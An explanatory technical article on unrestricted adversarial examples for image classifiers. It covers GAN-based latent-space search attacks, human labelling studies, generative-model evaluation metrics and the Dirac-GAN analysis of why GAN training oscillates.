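# GAN-generated unrestricted adversarial examples and the instability of GAN training on complex image datasets

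## Unrestricted adversarial examples and generative adversarial networks

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of animals and objects. An adversarial example is an image that the classifier gets wrong but people recognize at once. Most research has studied adversarial examples made by changing the pixels of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small to notice. Unrestricted adversarial examples can be any images that fool the classifier but not people, including ones that aren't altered copies of existing images. An attacker may photograph a new scene, render one on a computer, or produce one with a generative model, which is a program that makes new images resembling its training data.

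Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, were an early choice for generating unrestricted adversarial examples. The "adversarial" in their name refers to a contest between two networks during training, not to an attack on a classifier. GAN training is notoriously unstable, so an attack that relies on a GAN is difficult for reasons that have little to do with the classifier.

### Two sets of images

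Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined both kinds of adversarial example as sets. Let f be the target classifier, the fixed and already trained network that the attacker wants to fool. It gives a label to every possible digital image, however meaningless. Let o be an "oracle" that stands for human judgement. It gives labels only to images in a smaller set O, which contains the images that look realistic to people. T is a collection of test images from O, and ε is a small number. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

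A_p = { x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

and the unrestricted ones are

A_u = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

Each image in A_p lies within ε of a test image that the classifier labels correctly. People give both images the same label, but the classifier mislabels the one in A_p. The double bars denote the distance between two images, which researchers measure in several ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, and ℓ0 is the number of pixels that differ.

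A_p is a subset of A_u because every x in A_p belongs to O and satisfies o(x) ≠ f(x), which is all A_u requires. A_u also contains images that are not in A_p. Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign that an attacker manufactures from scratch, with a different font or a smaller size. If a picture of the sign is far from every test image and the classifier gets it wrong, the picture is in A_u but not in A_p. The same is true of a misclassified ordinary photograph with no correctly classified test image nearby, because the definition of A_u does not require an attacker.

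Some later work defines the term more narrowly. In *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing unrestricted adversarial examples on human viewers, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) define one as a modified version of a reference image that the classifier originally labelled correctly. People must still give it the original label and, on average, rate it as hardly more tampered-with than the originals. For simplicity, the paper explicitly excludes images made from scratch, so most GAN attacks meet the 2018 definition but not this one.

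### The missing label

Nobody has a program that computes o. If they did, they could use it as the classifier. Research on small perturbations avoids this problem by using the dataset's label for the original image x′. The change is too small to alter what people see, so o(x) must equal o(x′). A newly generated image has no original, so what it shows has to be established another way.

When a generator takes a class as part of its input, that class, called the intended label, can stand in for the image's true label. In *Generating Realistic Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs using Dual-Objective GAN Training*, Dunn, Melham and Kroening (2019) rely on this during training and count an image as misclassified whenever the classifier's output differs from the intended label. But the generator may not draw the class it was given. Suppose it is given the class 1 but draws an obvious 7, and the classifier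 labels the image 7. The classifier is right and the attack has failed, but an automatic count records a success. Such cases, called label flips, make the attack success rate, the share of generated images that the classifier gets wrong, hard to interpret unless people have looked at the images. Song and colleagues therefore used a generator to propose images and paid workers to label them.

The two papers also define the set of unrestricted adversarial examples differently. Song and colleagues define the oracle only on realistic images, so a malformed but legible digit does not qualify. Dunn and colleagues define the true label over the whole input space, so any image that people can recognise may qualify, however artificial it looks. They treat realism as a separate goal, which an image meets if people cannot reliably tell it from a natural one. A batch of legible digits with odd smears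 could therefore qualify in full under Dunn and colleagues' definition but hardly at all under that of Song and colleagues.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with a prize, in which human judges would settle the labelling question. They wanted a classifier that never makes a confident mistake, and doubted that work on small perturbations would produce one. A network that withstands slight changes to every pixel may still fail when the image is rotated a little. When Google announced the contest, Brown and Olsson (2018) pointed out in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that real attackers do not necessarily limit themselves to slight changes.

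An appendix to the proposal estimates how little of the space of images the older definition covers. It assumes images of 229 × 229 pixels with 256 possible values each, and an attacker who can change every value by up to 16. The neighbourhoods of all 40,152 test images in a standard benchmark then cover at most 40,152 × (32/256)^52,441 of the space, or about one image in 10^47,354. (The appendix gives 10^4,494, which is an arithmetic error.) Nearly all the remaining images are noise that no human judge would accept as a picture of anything, so the ratio is less alarming than it looks.

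The task is to tell birds from bicycles. A defender submits a program that labels each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. The program may abstain on any image an attacker sends, but it must correctly label 80 percent of a private set of clean images, so that it cannot win by always abstaining. Attackers receive the program's source code, training code and trained network. They may send any image of a bird or a bicycle, including a photograph, a computer rendering, a composite or the output of a generative model.

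At least three judges look at each submission, which counts only if all of them are certain that it shows one of the two classes and not the other. The object must be whole, unobstructed, and either real or photorealistically rendered. A single confident error on such an image breaks the defence. Half the prize pool was to go to the first defence that survived for 90 days after the organisers put a prize on it, and the other half to attackers.

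Having people inspect every image is about the cleanest way to supply the missing label, but it is slow, so the rules allowed each team only ten attacks a day. It also depends on a task where people rarely disagree about the label. For much the same reason, Song and colleagues chose digits and the sex of faces for their experiments rather than datasets with more complicated labels.

The contest's warm-up used three fixed attacks: two that adjusted pixels and one that shifted and rotated images. Brown and colleagues expected some ineffective defences to pass it. They built one themselves that added random noise to the input and rounded the output to 0 or 1, and it stopped both pixel attacks. A more serious entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, dated December 2019, scored 100 percent against all three attacks. In April 2020 the organisers were checking that entry and preparing the full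 contest, according to a July 2024 copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The last code change listed there was in September 2020.

### How a GAN works

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN as a game between two neural networks. The generator G turns a latent vector z, a list of random numbers, into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data rather than from G. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition driving both to improve.

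Both networks train on one formula:

min over G, max over D, of V(D, G) = E_x[ log D(x) ] + E_z[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

Here E_x is an average over real images and E_z an average over latent vectors. Both logarithms are at most zero, so V approaches zero when D scores real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. If D scores real images at 0.9 and generated ones at 0.1, V is 2 log 0.9, or about −0.21. If D cannot distinguish them and returns 0.5 for everything, V falls to −log 4, or about −1.39. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. This is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains that it is also called a minimax game because its solution has a minimisation on the outside and a maximisation on the inside.

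The theory behind the formula is tidy. Write p_data(x) for the density of real images at x and p_g(x) for the density of generated ones. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)). Putting that back into V leaves

−log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero only when they are identical. So the game has one solution, at which the generator reproduces the distribution of the data and the discriminator answers one half every time. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches it, on two conditions: the networks have enough capacity, and the discriminator attains its optimum at every step while the generator's distribution moves by small improvements. Real training adjusts the weights of finite networks, and the proof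 does not cover that.

In practice, training alternates between k small updates to the discriminator and one to the generator, with k = 1 in the original experiments. The generator never receives a real image and learns only from the gradient passed back through D, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise D's score. Early in training this gradient is weak, because D rejects crude images with near-certainty and log(1 − D(G(z))) is then almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point and much stronger gradients at the start. With this change the two losses are no longer exact opposites, so the version recommended in 2014 is not the zero-sum game in the theorem.

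A plain GAN draws whatever it likes. An attacker needs to know what each picture is supposed to show, so the class has to enter somewhere. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, a technical history of the field, describes three ways to do it:

- A conditional GAN feeds the class label y to both networks. The discriminator then judges whether x is a believable image of class y.
- An auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, gives the label to the generator only. The discriminator has a second output that predicts the class, and both networks gain when that prediction is correct. They still compete over real versus generated.
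- A projection discriminator adds two numbers together. One measures how well the image's features match a learned vector for class y, and the other measures how real the image looks regardless of class.

Song and colleagues searched the outputs of a trained AC-GAN for images that fool a classifier. Dunn and colleagues combined the first two designs, hoping to make images match their intended labels more reliably. None of the three designs guarantees a match, because a class loss only makes the right class more likely.

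### MNIST and ImageNet

Image datasets range in complexity from MNIST to ImageNet. MNIST has 60,000 labelled training images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Each image is greyscale and measures 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The version of ImageNet that most classifiers train on has 1.2 million colour photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them similar, such as different breeds of dog. The photographs vary in size, and researchers rescale them to suit the experiment. Shirvani describes an early GAN that worked at 64 × 64 pixels, while Brown and colleagues considered images of 229 × 229 pixels. With three colour channels, an image of that size has 157,323 numbers, about two hundred times as many as an MNIST image.

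The difference in content between MNIST and ImageNet matters as much as the difference in size. An MNIST generator has to learn ten digits on a blank background, while an ImageNet generator has to cover animals, vehicles and furniture from any angle and against any background. A result on digits is therefore weak evidence about results on photographs.

### Scoring generated images

People can judge whether generated images look real, but their verdicts shift with the set-up. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, asked paid annotators to separate generated images from real ones, and found that the results changed drastically once the annotators got feedback on their mistakes. They learned what to look for. The paper proposed an automatic alternative, the Inception Score (IS), which runs each generated image through Inception, a classifier trained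 on ImageNet:

IS = exp( E_x[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

Here, p(y|x) is the set of class probabilities that Inception returns for image x, p(y) is the average of these probabilities over all generated images, and KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) shows that with 1,000 classes, the score lies between 1 and 1,000.

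ImageNet's own validation images scored about 64 in Barratt and Sharma's test, far below the maximum IS. Shirvani lists ImageNet scores of 21.1 for a conditional GAN that appends the label, 28.5 for an AC-GAN and 29.7 for a projection discriminator. Because the IS is calculated without comparing generated images with real ones, a generator could in principle outscore the photographs it imitates. A generator that repeatedly produced the same unmistakable picture for each class would score close to 1,000. This is an extreme case of mode collapse, in which a generator makes only a few kinds of image and fails to reproduce the rest of the data. The IS detects mode collapse only when whole classes are missing.

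The Inception Score also depends on which version of the Inception network is used to compute it. Barratt and Sharma ran the same real images through two versions with almost equal accuracy, and the scores differed by 3.5 percent on ImageNet and 11.5 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They add that differences this large could explain some published claims of progress, and that the score is misleading on any dataset other than ImageNet.

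The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced as more consistent than the IS, does compare generated images with real ones. It takes the internal feature values that Inception computes for each image and summarises each collection by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

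FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and zero means that the two summaries agree. A generator that repeats one picture per class now pays for it, because its features vary too little. But two quite different collections can share a mean and a covariance, and the FID cannot separate them. It is also one number for two faults. A poor value may come from ugly images or from a narrow range of good ones, and the figure gives no hint which.

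Precision and recall measure the quality and coverage of generated images separately. The usual method draws a region around each real image in feature space, extending to its nearest few neighbours, and does the same for the generated images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the real regions, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the generated ones. A generator that repeats one excellent photograph can have perfect precision and almost no recall. Recall does not measure quality, since a generator can mix poor images with good ones and still cover most of the data. A few outliers can inflate either score by enlarging the regions around them.

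Barratt and Sharma note that a generator that memorises its training data can score well on most such metrics, including the IS and the FID. By construction, it would also do well on precision and recall. A more serious problem for adversarial examples is that none of the four formulas includes the intended label, so a generator that draws a flawless 7 each time it should draw a 1 would score just as well. Fazlija and colleagues, citing earlier work, add that automatic measures predict human perception poorly, which is why claims about these attacks ultimately rest on studies with human viewers.

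### Two meanings of "dual-objective training"

The phrase "dual-objective training" refers to two different proposals in this literature. Dunn and colleagues train one generator with two objectives, to make images that look real and that the target classifier misclassifies. Welfert, Otstot and colleagues (2023), in *(α_D, α_G)-GANs*, give the generator and the discriminator different loss functions to make GAN training more stable, and they use no target classifier.

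## Searching a trained GAN for images that fool a classifier

A classifier with 99% accuracy will still mislabel some of the images a good generator produces, but finding them by random sampling would be slow. Song and colleagues instead train a GAN, freeze it, and adjust the latent vector step by step until the target classifier mislabels the generated image. Each step follows the classifier's gradient, so the attacker needs full access to the classifier.

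### Training the generator

The GAN is an AC-GAN, whose class-predicting part is called the auxiliary classifier. Song and colleagues build it as a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator returns a score of any size instead of a probability. Let D(x) be that score and C(y|x) the auxiliary classifier's confidence that image x belongs to class y. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

−E[ D(G(z, y)) + log C(y|G(z, y)) ]

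This falls when the discriminator scores the generated images higher, and when the auxiliary classifier is surer of the intended class. (The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm. That would reward unrecognisable images, so it is presumably a typing error.) The discriminator and the auxiliary classifier together minimise

E[ D(G(z, y)) ] − E[ D(x) ] − E[ log C(y|x) ] + λ E[ (‖∇D(x̃)‖₂ − 1)² ]

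The two averages of D push the scores of generated images down and those of real images up, while the logarithm term trains the auxiliary classifier to predict the labels of real images. The term multiplied by λ is a gradient penalty, added to stabilise training. It keeps the slope of D close to 1 at x̃, a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one.

The GAN trained on every available image, including the test images, but the classifiers trained only on the official training sets. For SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View, the GAN had about 630,000 images and the classifier had 73,257. Song and colleagues assume that attackers can obtain many images, which is reasonable but gives the attack an advantage.

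### The three-part loss

The attacker chooses a class y to draw and a wrong class t for the classifier to report. The program draws a starting vector z⁰ of m random numbers from the standard normal distribution, sets z equal to it, and moves z by gradient descent to reduce

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

where

L₀ = −log f(t|G(z, y))

L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max( |zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − r, 0 )

L₂ = −log C(y|G(z, y))

and f(t|x) is the target classifier's confidence that x belongs to class t.

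L₀ is large when the classifier's confidence in t is low, so minimizing it steers the search away from images that the classifier labels correctly. If the attacker will accept any wrong class, they replace f(t|G(z, y)) with the classifier's highest confidence in a class other than y.

L₁ is zero while every entry of z stays within a small distance r of its starting value, and grows as any entry moves farther away. Without it, searches from different starting points might all end at the same image. It also keeps z near a vector of the kind used to train the generator.

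L₂ is meant to prevent label flips, such as a 1 turning into a 7. It rises when the auxiliary classifier stops recognising class y. This works only if the auxiliary and target classifiers make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They set λ₂ to zero in all their MNIST experiments, so the loss had no term to check that the image still showed the intended digit. They used L₂ only on SVHN and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) point out in *AT-GAN* that even there L₂ does not guarantee a realistic image.

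After a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500 depending on the experiment, the program checks whether the classifier labels the image t. If so, it keeps the image. Otherwise it draws a new z⁰ and starts again, repeating until it succeeds. When Wang and colleagues timed the method on MNIST, 1,000 images took at least two and a half minutes, compared with 1.8 seconds for projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard perturbation attack. PGD repeatedly nudges the pixels of an existing image to make the classifier err, and pulls them back whenever they exceed the permitted change.

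The noise-augmented version of the attack searches over pixels as well. It replaces G(z, y) with

G(z, y) + ε · tanh(τ)

where τ has one adjustable number per pixel value. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value changes by more than ε. Song and colleagues argue that small noise should alter neither the quality of an image nor its true label. They set ε to 0.03 for SVHN and CelebA but to 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and 0.3 is not small.

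Ordinary perturbation attacks are a special case of this formula, in which the generator is a lookup table that returns test images and λ₁ is so large that z stays fixed. The attack can then adjust only the noise.

### Human judges and certified defences

Song and colleagues had five crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label each image, and took the majority vote as the true label. Workers could choose "N/A" if an image looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6 percent of the majority votes matched the dataset's labels. The generated images were harder to label, and all five workers agreed on only about half of them.

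The first targets were two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced one of them, a network with a single hidden layer. For each test image, the defence computes an upper limit on how far a wrong class's score can rise above the right one's when every pixel may change by up to ε. If the limit is below zero, no attack of that size, known or not, can succeed on that image. With ε at 0.1, the certificate caps the error on MNIST test images under attack at 35 percent. The other defence, by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, caps it at 5.8 percent.

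Song and colleagues made 1,000 images per digit for each classifier. They added no noise and accepted any wrong answer from the classifier. The workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6 percent of the images made against Raghunathan's network and 88.8 percent of those made against Kolter and Wong's.

Because the program restarts until the classifier errs, every image the workers saw was already misclassified. The 86.6 percent is therefore the share of misclassified images that still showed the right digit, not the share of searches that succeeded. A classifier that withstood 99 searches in 100 would get the same figure as one that withstood none, if the images were equally legible. The paper prints the workers' figures next to the certified limits of 35 and 5.8 percent, but those limits are shares of all test images, so the two sets of numbers measure different things.

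The differences between digits reflect the generator more than the defences. Workers accepted over 96 percent of the intended 8s but only 48.3 percent of the 1s made against Raghunathan's network and 57.3 percent of those made against Kolter and Wong's. No other digit fell below 80 percent. About half of the 1s counted as successful attacks were therefore failures.

The results do not break the certificates, as Song and colleagues themselves say. Each certificate covers only images within 0.1 per pixel of a given test image, and a digit generated from scratch will normally lie outside all of those neighbourhoods. The results do show that a network can keep its guarantee and still misclassify many legible digits.

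An attacker could also get past these defences by using PGD with a larger ε. Song and colleagues found that PGD succeeded 86.0 percent of the time against Raghunathan's network with ε raised to 0.31, and 83.5 percent of the time against Kolter and Wong's with ε raised to 0.2. They then showed workers each adversarial image beside a random real one and asked which was synthetic, a question that guessing would answer correctly 50 percent of the time.

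| Classifier attacked | PGD images spotted | GAN images spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The GAN images were less conspicuous, but workers still picked them out about three times in four. Song and colleagues count only realistic images as unrestricted adversarial examples, yet many of theirs were legible digits that did not look quite real. The test also casts doubt on the realism of the noise-augmented MNIST images, since their noise limit of 0.3 is close to the 0.31 at which workers spotted PGD images most easily.

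### Adversarially trained classifiers and transfer

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to a classifier's training data. Song and colleagues attacked three classifiers trained this way on PGD images: their own networks for SVHN and for telling male from female faces in CelebA, and an MNIST network published by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. This time Song's team chose the wrong class in advance and made 100 images for every pair of intended and wrong class.

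| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | PGD success | Search, no noise | Search, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The search columns again give the share of misclassified images whose intended label the workers confirmed, while the PGD column gives the share of attempts that worked, so the gap between 10.4 and 85.2 percent does not mean that the search was eight times as effective. It is still good evidence that classifiers that had learned to resist small perturbations made many errors that a generator could find. The SVHN network is a weak test of this, since PGD already fooled it more than half the time.

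Wang and colleagues later ran the same search on other classifiers and reported success rates between 43.6 and 87.8 percent on MNIST. These rates appear to be shares of all searches, including failed ones, with no vote on the images' true labels, so some of the successes may be label flips.

An attacker without access to a classifier can still attack it if images made against one network also fool others. To test this, Song and colleagues took the MNIST images made against Madry's network, kept those whose labels the workers had confirmed, and ran five other classifiers on them. Because the labels had been checked and the search had not targeted any of these five classifiers, their error rates measure how often the images fool networks they were not made to fool.

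Without noise, the images transferred poorly. The same architecture with ordinary training labelled 95.1 percent of them correctly, and two versions of a ResNet labelled 92.7 and 93.7 percent correctly. Raghunathan's network had the lowest accuracy, 77.1 percent, down from 95.8 percent on ordinary digits. Most of the noise-free images exploited faults specific to one network. With noise, accuracy fell from 98.2 to 63.0 percent for Kolter and Wong's network and from 99.3 to 73.8 percent for the ordinarily trained ResNet. Much of the transfer seems to come from the added noise rather than from how the generator drew the digits.

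### Why the search succeeds

Song and colleagues explain their success by extending an older argument about small perturbations. That argument assumes a two-class classifier that decides by a roughly linear score, s(x) ≈ w·x + b. An attacker who shifts each of the n pixel values by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about ε·n if the weights average about 1 in absolute value. Each shift is tiny, but an image has so many pixels that the total can change the classifier's answer.

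The same reasoning applies to the latent vector. If the classifier's score for a generated image is roughly linear in z, then

s(G(z, y)) ≈ w_G·z + b_G

and shifting all m latent numbers by ε changes the score by about ε·m. The paper argues that m is large enough for this to change the answer too.

The argument assumes an ideal generator, one that produces a legitimate image of class y for any z. This assumption removes the hardest part of the problem, because any change in the classifier's answer is then the classifier's mistake. The argument also relies on a large number of dimensions, which makes it weaker for latent vectors than for pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, while a latent vector may have 64 or 128 entries. With so few entries, the sizes of the weights in w_G matter a good deal, and the argument leaves them out.

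An appendix to the paper drops the ideal generator and asks which network is more likely to be at fault when the intended label and the classifier's answer disagree. It considers a random matrix W with m inputs and n outputs, whose entries are independent and no larger than K in absolute value. If no input changes by more than ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

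4εK · √( m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n ) + εKm

This limit is lower when there are few inputs and many outputs, as in a generator, which turns a short vector into many pixels. A classifier does the reverse, turning many pixels into a few scores. The generator should therefore be more stable than the classifier, which makes the classifier the more likely cause.

Song and colleagues call their assumptions strong and say that they have not proved the result for non-linear functions. The entries of a trained network's matrices are also not independent. An upper limit on how far the outputs can move does not show how far they do move, so a looser limit for the classifier does not prove that it is less steady. Averaging over pixels is another problem, because a short stroke in a few dozen pixels can turn a 1 into a 7 while hardly changing the average. The workers' verdicts on the 1s suggest that the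 generator was quite often at fault.

### Searching near a given image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had already searched a GAN's latent space, but they started from an existing image. They trained a Wasserstein GAN and then a separate network, the inverter I, which estimates the latent vector that would reproduce a given image x. The attack looks for the nearest latent vector whose image gets a different answer:

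z* = argmin ‖z̃ − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

The search needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works on random forests, which have no gradients. One version samples thousands of latent vectors close to I(x), generates their images, classifies them, and widens the range until the prediction changes for at least one image. A second version starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, which is about four times faster.

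Zhao and colleagues acknowledge their implicit assumption that staying close to a real image preserves its class, and report that large moves sometimes produced images that seemed to belong to another class. Their experiment with photographs of churches and towers shows how easily this happens. The search turned "church" into "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings, and in some cases changing a tree into a tower, so a classifier that labels the result "tower" may well be right.

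Their human study was small and inconclusive, with 20 MNIST digits and 13 responses to each question. Participants said the altered digits looked handwritten 88 percent of the time when the target was a random forest and 71 percent when it was LeNet, a more accurate neural network. Participants were not asked to name the digit.

Zhao and colleagues were mainly interested in how far the search had to travel. The average distance was 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet, and across 80 classifiers, the more accurate ones generally required longer moves. They propose using this distance to compare classifiers without labelled data. It can serve that purpose even if some of the images have changed class, though those images would not be successful attacks.

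### What the search demands of the generator

The accuracy of the generator's labels limits the search. Even on MNIST, the easy case, the digit 1 caused trouble. Song and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, because they preferred images that are easy to label, so their results don't show how well the method works on objects.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) searched conditional GANs on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of latent vectors, keeps those that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the intended class, and recombines them. Two people then judged each image that fooled the classifier. With the larger of two mutation sizes, the search produced 96 such images on MNIST. The judges recognised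 67 as digits, and 42 still showed the intended digit. On CIFAR-10, the search had a success rate of 100 percent by automatic count and produced 69 images, but the judges recognised objects in only 22, and only 5 (7 percent) showed the intended class. Some of the drop from MNIST may reflect how hard it is to recognise anything in a photograph of 32 × 32 pixels.

The generator must also draw well from latent vectors that it rarely or never met in training, because a search driven by the classifier's gradient has no reason to stay among the common ones. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, saw the effect directly. They searched a ready-made GAN for company logos that a traffic-sign detector would report as signs. When they optimised only for deception, the logos looked visibly artificial. They then added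 a penalty based on the mean μ and variance σ² of the entries of z,

log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

which is zero when μ is 0 and σ² is 1, as in the normal distribution used for training. With the penalty, the adversarial logos looked about as natural as the GAN's ordinary ones. Maryam and colleagues likewise found it essential to keep each latent number within the range seen in training.

Staying close to typical vectors has a price. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, worked with StyleGAN2, a GAN that first converts z into an intermediate vector w. They pulled w towards its average w̄ by the rule

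w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

and then blended it with the vector of a rival class until the classifier changed its answer. With no pull (ψ = 1), two judges accepted 11 of 25 MNIST images as valid examples of the intended digit. At ψ = 0.6 they accepted 20 of 25, but the accepted images differed less from one another, with an average perceptual distance of 0.152 instead of 0.194. The samples are small. On CIFAR-10 the same change raised the number from 13 to 17.

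Song and colleagues' version of the method also needs an auxiliary classifier, both to train the generator and to compute L₂. That ties it to AC-GANs, which have had difficulty with the thousand classes of ImageNet. Kotuliak and colleagues could do without an auxiliary classifier because they had no class to preserve. A logo that the detector takes for a traffic sign is a mistake unless the search has turned it into a picture of a sign. An attack on an ordinary classifier needs a source for the intended class, and the generator must already draw that class well before the search begins. Training such a generator was difficult even on small images. Zhao and colleagues used images no larger than 64 × 64 pixels and had to balance the capacities of the generator, the discriminator and the inverter carefully to keep the model from collapsing.

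## Why GAN training oscillates instead of settling

The convergence proof by Goodfellow and colleagues does not cover real training, in which both networks are updated in small steps. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses a GAN small enough to work out by hand to show that such training may never settle.

### A GAN with two parameters

Every real "image" in the example is the number 0. The generator has one parameter, θ, and always outputs θ, so it is perfect when θ = 0. The discriminator also has one parameter, ψ, and gives an input x the score ψx, where a high score means "generated". Mescheder and colleagues call this the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point.

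The standard GAN formula then becomes

L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

where f turns a score into the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator gives to the right answer. The second term is constant because the real data point always scores 0. The discriminator's updates raise L and the generator's lower it. If both take a step of size h at the same moment,

θ_new = θ − h f′(θψ) ψ

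ψ_new = ψ + h f′(θψ) θ

where f′(t) = 1/(1 + e^t) is the slope of f. Neither parameter moves only when θ and ψ are both 0. At that point the generator is right and the discriminator returns one half for everything, which is the solution that the theory predicts.

To see whether training gets there, square the two updates and add them. The cross terms, −2hf′(θψ)θψ and +2hf′(θψ)θψ, cancel, which leaves

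θ_new² + ψ_new² = (1 + h² f′(θψ)²) · (θ² + ψ²)

The factor in front is greater than 1 for any step size, so every step ends farther from the solution than it began, unless training starts at the solution.

Suppose θ = 1, ψ = 0 and h = 0.1. Since f′(0) is 1/2, the first step leaves θ at 1 and raises ψ to 0.05, so the squared distance from the origin goes from 1 to 1.0025. After a second step, θ is 0.9976, ψ is 0.0988 and the squared distance is 1.0049. The generator's θ is moving toward 0, but the discriminator's slope ψ keeps growing. When θ reaches 0, ψ is near its largest value, so θ continues past 0 and becomes negative. It turns back only after ψ has fallen and changed sign, and then it overshoots 0 in the other direction.

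Near the solution, a full lap around it takes about 126 steps and increases the squared distance from it, θ² + ψ², by about 37 percent. Cutting the step size h to 0.01 reduces the growth to about 3 percent per lap. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the squared distance stays constant and the path is a circle.

GAN training usually updates the two networks in turn, so the discriminator responds to θ_new rather than θ. Write a for h f′(0), which is 0.05 in the example. Close to the solution the updates are roughly

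θ_new = θ − aψ

ψ_new = ψ + aθ_new

and a little algebra shows that they leave θ² + ψ² − aθψ exactly unchanged. For any a below 2 that is the equation of an ellipse, so training goes round and round it. The discriminator's later information cancels the outward drift but supplies no inward pull. Extra discriminator updates don't help either: k of them per generator update act like a step √k times as long. This approximation can't rule out a very slow drift inwards, but Mescheder and colleagues ran the full system and saw stable cycles with no sign of convergence.

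Simultaneous steps still spiral outwards near the solution under the alternative generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, so the zero-sum loss is not the cause. The alternative replaces f′(θψ) with f′(−θψ) in the update for θ, but both equal 1/2 at the solution. With infinitely small steps, training under this loss does converge, but slowly. The distance to the solution shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is training time, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as long.

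### The zero-centred gradient penalty

When θ = 0, L is the same for every ψ. Training therefore does not flatten the discriminator when the generator is perfect, and any remaining slope pushes the generator away again. Shirvani notes that for training to stop once the generator matches the data, the discriminator's slope on real data should be zero.

A zero-centred gradient penalty charges the discriminator for having a slope. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets its strength, and the discriminator's update becomes

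ψ_new = ψ + h( f′(θψ) θ − γψ )

The behaviour near the solution depends on two eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how the parameters move there. A negative real part means that the distance shrinks, and an imaginary part means that the path rotates. Without the penalty the eigenvalues are ±i/2, which is rotation and nothing else. With it they are

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

and their real parts are negative for every γ above zero. At γ = 1 the square root vanishes and both eigenvalues equal −1/2, so the rotation is gone too. By the linear approximation, a hundred steps of size 0.1 from θ = 1, ψ = 0 then bring θ down to about 0.04.

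Too large a penalty slows training, because a nearly flat discriminator gives the generator little gradient to follow. At γ = 2, for example, the eigenvalues are about −0.13 and −1.87, and the one closer to zero limits the speed of convergence. A penalty that is too small also fails if the steps are large, because simultaneous steps drift outwards without it. At a step size of h = 0.1, the penalty outweighs this drift only if γ is above 0.025.

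Adding random noise to both real and generated inputs has a similar effect. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the eigenvalues are −σ²/4 ± √(σ⁴/16 − 1/4), and the rotation stops at σ² = 2. Earlier researchers derived a zero-centred penalty as an approximation to this noise.

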